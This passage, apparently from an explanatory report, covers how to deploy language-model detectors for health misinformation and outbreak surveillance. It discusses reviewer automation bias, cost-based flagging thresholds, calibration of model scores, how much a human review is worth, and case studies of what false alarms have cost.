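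Double review works best when the two reviewers can't influence each other. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. Showing both reviewers the model's label makes them more likely to miss the same errors. In the New York experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers agreed with rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. High agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

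A supervisor can also plant test cases, such as harmless posts wrongly flagged, among the real ones. The experiments measured reviewers' errors this way. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 69%. The planted errors have to resemble the detector's real ones. Beck and colleagues' workers, for example, would have looked very reliable if the researchers had planted only typing errors. Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, but that is harder to establish than their value for measurement.

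Warnings about particular cases are promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of its answers. Some doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone.

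The traffic light may work less well on a detector's real mistakes than on errors that researchers invented, because the other models might share the real mistakes. An agency would need to test such warnings on mistakes that its detector has made.

The evidence for rotating reviewers and limiting their volume is mostly indirect. Moving reviewers between flagged posts, unflagged samples and unaided labelling should give them practice at judging without the model. A daily limit should give them time to disagree with the model. GPHIN's analysts, with about a minute per article, lacked that time. An agency could use planted cases to find when accuracy starts to fall during a shift, then set the limit below that point.

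### When the model is better than the reviewer

Human review can make a good model's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

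The table includes two experiments from that analysis, on fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, and two newer ones on medical questions.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 83% | 88% |

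The last figure comes from the study's counts, which imply that the model was right in 644 of 736 decisions and the doctors it assisted in 608. In the diagnosis trial, the difference between the model and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. The same may apply to reviewers of health claims as detectors improve.

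This objection is strongest when reviewers recheck everything, but a platform usually asks them to check only flagged posts. In the earlier example of a rare myth, the detector was right about 99% of 100,000 videos, yet 997 of its 1,252 flags were wrong. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones makes far more mistakes per video than the detector, but would cut wrongful removals from 997 to about 200. About 25 more videos that support the myth would stay up.

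With a much more precise detector, the same reviewer could do more harm than good. If only 20 of 1,000 flags were wrong, the reviewer would prevent 16 wrongful removals but leave up 98 videos that the platform meant to remove. The platform might still keep the reviewer if a wrongful removal did much more harm than a missed video. Otherwise, it could reserve human review for appeals, random samples and the kinds of posts that people are known to judge better than the detector.

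People do better than a model on some cases even when the model does better on average. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that doctors and the public in the skin-disease study outperformed AI on images with atypical symptoms or distracting features. For health claims, similar cases might include posts that use local slang or mention a treatment that appeared last week. An agency can find these cases by comparing the detector with unaided reviewers on each type of post.

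A surveillance team can also combine the reviewer's and the model's judgements without letting either influence the other. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often do better than either alone. In a simple version, the reviewer and the model label each post separately, and a second expert checks it if they disagree. Someone still has to phone the clinic to confirm an outbreak report, however accurately the model interprets the text.

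## How to weigh scale against the cost of errors

A detector can read more posts in a day than a team of experts could in a year, but it can also make more mistakes. Whether to act on a flag depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm would come from acting on a false flag or ignoring a correct one.

### When to act on a flag

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, C_false the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a right one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it does harm only if the flag is wrong. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

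(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose a platform decides that wrongly removing a post does 10 units of harm and leaving up a false claim does 2. It should remove a post only if p, the probability that the claim is false, is above 10/12, or 0.83, so it should leave up a post that is 80% likely to be false. Now suppose an agency keeps a watch list of possible outbreaks. Following up a harmless report wastes a phone call, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and overlooking a real outbreak does 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the agency should follow up a report even if it is 90% likely to be harmless.

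People can reasonably hold very different views of how bad the same action is. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) assumes that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, which gives a removal threshold of 0.17 instead of 0.83. Yadav calls this weighting "a contested value choice".

Which detector to use also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested mostly small open models on harmful and harmless texts. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, OLMo would make about 120 mistakes and Qwen about 181. If each miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, the weighted totals are about 364 for OLMo and 220 for Qwen.

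### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that flags scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that ranking posts in the right order isn't enough. If flags scored 0.90 are right only 60% of the time, the platform in the example would remove those posts at an expected cost of 4 units each, compared with 1.2 for leaving them up.

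Yadav found a gap between stated probabilities and human judgments in a cheap commercial model that gives quick yes-or-no decisions. When the model rated comments 97% likely to be toxic, only 49% of human raters, on average, called them toxic. Yadav also tested fourteen models from leading companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 56 comments. Their stated probabilities were off by an average of 5 to 19 percentage points, though 56 comments are too few to rank the models reliably.

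A model can be badly overconfident and still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems. It tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve. Judging posts is a very different task, so the gap between estimated and actual success may be larger or smaller there.

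Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number for each model, cut the average calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. The method converts a score to log-odds, divides by the chosen number and converts the result back. Dividing by 3 turns a score of 0.97 into 0.76, which is too low for removal in the example. Scaling keeps the posts in the same order, so the detector doesn't get better at telling them apart.

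An agency should make this adjustment with expert labels for a random sample of the posts it will actually scan. Half of Hu's texts were harmful, and a detector calibrated on such a balanced set will greatly overestimate the probability of a rare claim. A score of 0.80 on that set means odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of posts contain the claim, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust the decision rule when the mix of cases or the costs of errors change.

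### When a review is worth its cost

A platform can also pay a reviewer to decide. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer is always right. A review is the cheapest option when r is below both (1 − p) × C_false and p × C_miss, that is, when p is between r / C_miss and 1 − r / C_false. In the removal example with r = 0.5, the platform should send the reviewer posts with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.95.

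| Probability that the flag is right | Expected cost of removing | Expected cost of leaving up | Cost of review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Leave up |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Review |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | Review |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | Remove |

A platform should pay at most 1.67 units for a review here, which is the expected cost of an automatic decision at the threshold of 0.83. For the outbreak watch list, the limit is 0.98 units, slightly less than the cost of a phone call, so the agency might as well skip the separate review and make the phone call.

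Real reviewers make mistakes too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of those mistakes. If the reviewer is right in a share a of cases, then

cost of referral = r + (1 − a) × [p × C_miss + (1 − p) × C_false]

The range of posts worth reviewing in the removal example shrinks quickly as the reviewer gets worse.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Probabilities at which review is cheapest |
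|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| 65% or lower | None |

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer does better than the model on the cases referred, but it can reduce the harm from errors even when accuracy stays the same. When p is 0.90, removing every such post is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who is also right 90% of the time is still worth paying, because most of the reviewer's mistakes would be false claims left up, which do much less harm than wrongful removals.

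The formula assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on right and wrong flags. A reviewer who tends to agree with the detector will make most of their mistakes on the wrong flags. If such a reviewer confirms every right flag and half of the wrong ones, review is worthwhile only between 0.79 and 0.90.

Referring the wrong cases for review can cost more than referring none. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied about 900 moderation decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of which were wrong. They counted each error as 1 unit and each review as 0.64, so having no review would have cost 150 units. When they used the model's own probabilities to choose cases, they referred 339, and the reviews alone would have cost 217 units.

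They then trained a second model to predict errors from several signals, and it needed only 148 reviews. They report that this reduced the cost from $127 to $38, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Their published scores imply that the system caught 105 of the 150 errors. The remaining 45 errors and the 148 reviews would cost about 140 units, a saving of 7% rather than 70%.

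### Compared with what?

A detector that misses half of all outbreaks may still be worth having if the alternative is to miss nearly all of them. In New York's restaurant pilot, only 3% of the recent illnesses described in reviews had also been reported to the city's complaint line. The city found three outbreaks from 893 flagged reviews, or 0.3%, while about 1% of complaints to its line are linked to an outbreak, according to Harrison and colleagues. But it probably would not have found those three outbreaks otherwise.

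Having a person read a small random sample would have found far fewer reports of illness. The epidemiologist found 499 in the 893 flagged reviews, but would have expected to find only one or two of those in 893 reviews chosen at random.

Older automated systems do not set a high standard either. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* found that the Solomon Islands' surveillance algorithm detected 12% of simulated outbreaks that caused a small rise in patients and 41% of those that caused a very large one. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found no method reliable enough for a large surveillance system. The methods that caught the most outbreaks also produced enough false alarms to overwhelm an epidemiologist.

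Doing nothing can also be the better option. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that used emergency calls to look for contaminated water. All 85 alarms it produced in 17 months were false. Health officials considered five a month too many, and the team added another rule to reduce the number.

### What false alarms have cost

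Few studies estimate the cost of false alarms in surveillance, and those that do mostly cover systems without language models. They suggest that checking a false alarm is usually cheap, but acting on one can be very expensive.

During the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers and the public reported possible cases to an alert centre in Beni. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* (Keita, Lucaccioni and colleagues, 2021) reports 194,768 alerts from August 2018 to June 2020. Of these, 804 were confirmed or probable cases, about one in 242. The system cost $353,525, or $1.80 per alert and about $440 per case found.

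By the threshold rule, following up the average alert was worthwhile if finding a case was worth more than about $440, which seems very likely for a disease that killed two-thirds of the people known to have caught it in that epidemic. The true cost was probably higher, because the published budget doesn't list pay for the field teams that investigated the alerts. Keita and colleagues also didn't estimate how many of the 804 cases would have been found without the system.

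*A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* (Ding, Sauerborn and colleagues, 2015) studied early warning in four rural Chinese counties. Over 15 months, the system produced 40 signals, and investigators confirmed five as outbreaks of influenza, chickenpox or mumps. Running the system cost roughly $43,000 per confirmed outbreak, excluding set-up costs, and checking signals made up only 0.8% of the annual operating cost. Language models could lower the cost of collecting and sorting reports, but a country would still have to decide whether finding a few more outbreaks of mumps was worth the money.

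Japan's experience with the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, shows the harm that acting on a false signal can do. In March 2013, a newspaper reported that a teenager had trouble walking after being vaccinated, and other alarming stories followed. A government committee examined the cases in May and found no safety signal, but in June it suspended the official recommendation. A later study in Nagoya, *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms*, also found no link. Vaccination coverage fell from at least 70% to under 1% within a year, and the recommendation did not return until 2022. Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, cite a modelling estimate of 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

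Investigating the girls' symptoms was right, even though the vaccine turned out not to be the cause. The harm came from the public's reaction and from the government's decision to suspend the recommendation. An agency therefore needs at least two thresholds, a low one for starting an investigation and a much higher one for changing its advice.

There seem to be no published estimates of the average harm that wrongful removals of health content cause speakers or their audiences. The evidence is mainly individual cases. Buckley (2025) describes nearly 100 submissions to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, about platforms suppressing information on abortion. People chose to send these in, so the submissions can't be used to estimate an error rate. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reports that Instagram closed the Vulva Gallery, an account whose educational drawings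 Britain's National Health Service had used. Its creator lost nine years of work and a main source of income.

Without better figures for how harmful each error is, a platform can try a range of estimates. If a wrongful removal is between 2 and 10 times as bad as a miss, the removal threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.91. Posts that score above or below that range are easy to decide, so the platform can concentrate on those within it.

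### Objections to weighing costs

Adding up costs can hide who bears them. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the customers a company would lose, so their method would assign no cost to an error that silenced a patient but drove no customers away. In Beni, nearly 30,000 alerts met the investigators' test for suspected Ebola but turned out to be something else. The patients who were alive had to go to an isolation or treatment centre for testing. The whole region benefited from the search, but the $1.80 per alert doesn't include the burden on those patients.

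Organisations can partly solve this by setting limits before they minimise the total. A platform could require that no more than one in twenty removals be wrong in any language, even if a looser rule would give a lower total. It could also involve the people likely to be harmed by errors when it decides how heavily to weigh them. These measures prevent a large benefit to most users from justifying unlimited harm to a few, though they don't make the burden equal.

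Another objection is that some costs don't belong on one scale. It is hard to say how many deleted posts are as bad as one death, or what a loss of trust in doctors is worth. The benefits of surveillance are also hard to value. *Valuing Health Surveillance as an Information System* argues that economic studies tend to assume a short, simple path from information to action to better health, and so undervalue surveillance of problems that take years to control. Their results also vary a lot between systems. *Evaluating the Integration of One Health in Surveillance Systems for Antimicrobial Use* describes two studies of combined human and animal surveillance. One found no benefit for a food-borne infection in Switzerland, and the other found savings of over a million euros for West Nile virus in Italy.

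Any threshold implies a ratio of costs, whether or not anyone has written it down. A platform that removes everything scored above 0.5 treats a wrongful removal as no worse than a miss. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it, which is a good reason to publish the costs, but it doesn't show that every value can be traded. If users have a right to a human decision on appeal, a platform shouldn't drop it because the calculation favours automation. Rights of this kind should limit the options before anyone compares their costs.

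Rare disasters are also difficult to weigh because they can dominate an average. In a model of an anthrax attack, *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* estimated that detecting the attack on the eighth day instead of the ninth would save several billion dollars. But *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* found that automated surveillance regularly detected an outbreak before doctors did only when it was sensitive enough to raise a false alarm every ten days, and then it was only about one day faster.

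Suppose that day is worth $3 billion and an attack happens once a century. There would be about 3,650 false alarms per attack, and the system would pay for itself as long as each false alarm cost less than about $820,000. If an attack happens once in 10,000 years, the limit falls to about $8,200. Nobody knows the true rate, so the calculation could justify almost any budget. Whatever the rate, staff time is limited, and false alarms take it away from diseases such as measles.

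A fixed budget for follow-ups is more practical. Yu and colleagues show that an agency with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected savings. The agency could reserve perhaps a fifth of its reviews for unlikely but catastrophic events. It could start with a phone call or a laboratory test, and should require much stronger evidence before handing out antibiotics to a whole city.

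The threshold rule also treats each post separately, although many errors can have the same cause. Wrongly removing 1,000 posts scattered across a platform does a different kind of harm from removing 1,000 posts by methadone patients because the detector misreads their slang. The second error could end a whole conversation among those patients. Clio Wood, co-founder of the campaign group CensHERship, similarly says in Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content* that algorithms don't distinguish explicit content from women's health education. When Yadav repeated the same questions five times, the cheap model's scores barely changed, so running the detector again won't help much.

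One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them all, while a thousand unrelated mistakes by tired reviewers are much harder to find. Platforms can look for clusters of similar removals and have a person check a few before the rest go through. They should also treat the loss of a whole group's posts as worse than the same number of scattered removals.

The hardest objection to answer with numbers is that a government could later use a monitoring tool for suppression. An agency that counts posts criticising a vaccine may also hold a list of the people who wrote them. A later government could use that list to demand that the posts be taken down or to punish the writers, some of whom the detector would have flagged wrongly. This risk is easy to leave out of the comparison because it depends on other people's future decisions, and there seems to be no good estimate of how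 likely it is.

Refusing to build the detector offers limited protection, since a government that wants one can now instruct an ordinary language model to do the same job. The stored data are a more serious danger, because posts since deleted by their writers would be hard to collect again. An agency that needs only a count can delete names and links once experts have checked their sample. It can also publish the list of claims it tracks. A law barring other uses of the data would help too, but a later government could repeal it, whereas it can't recover names the agency has deleted.
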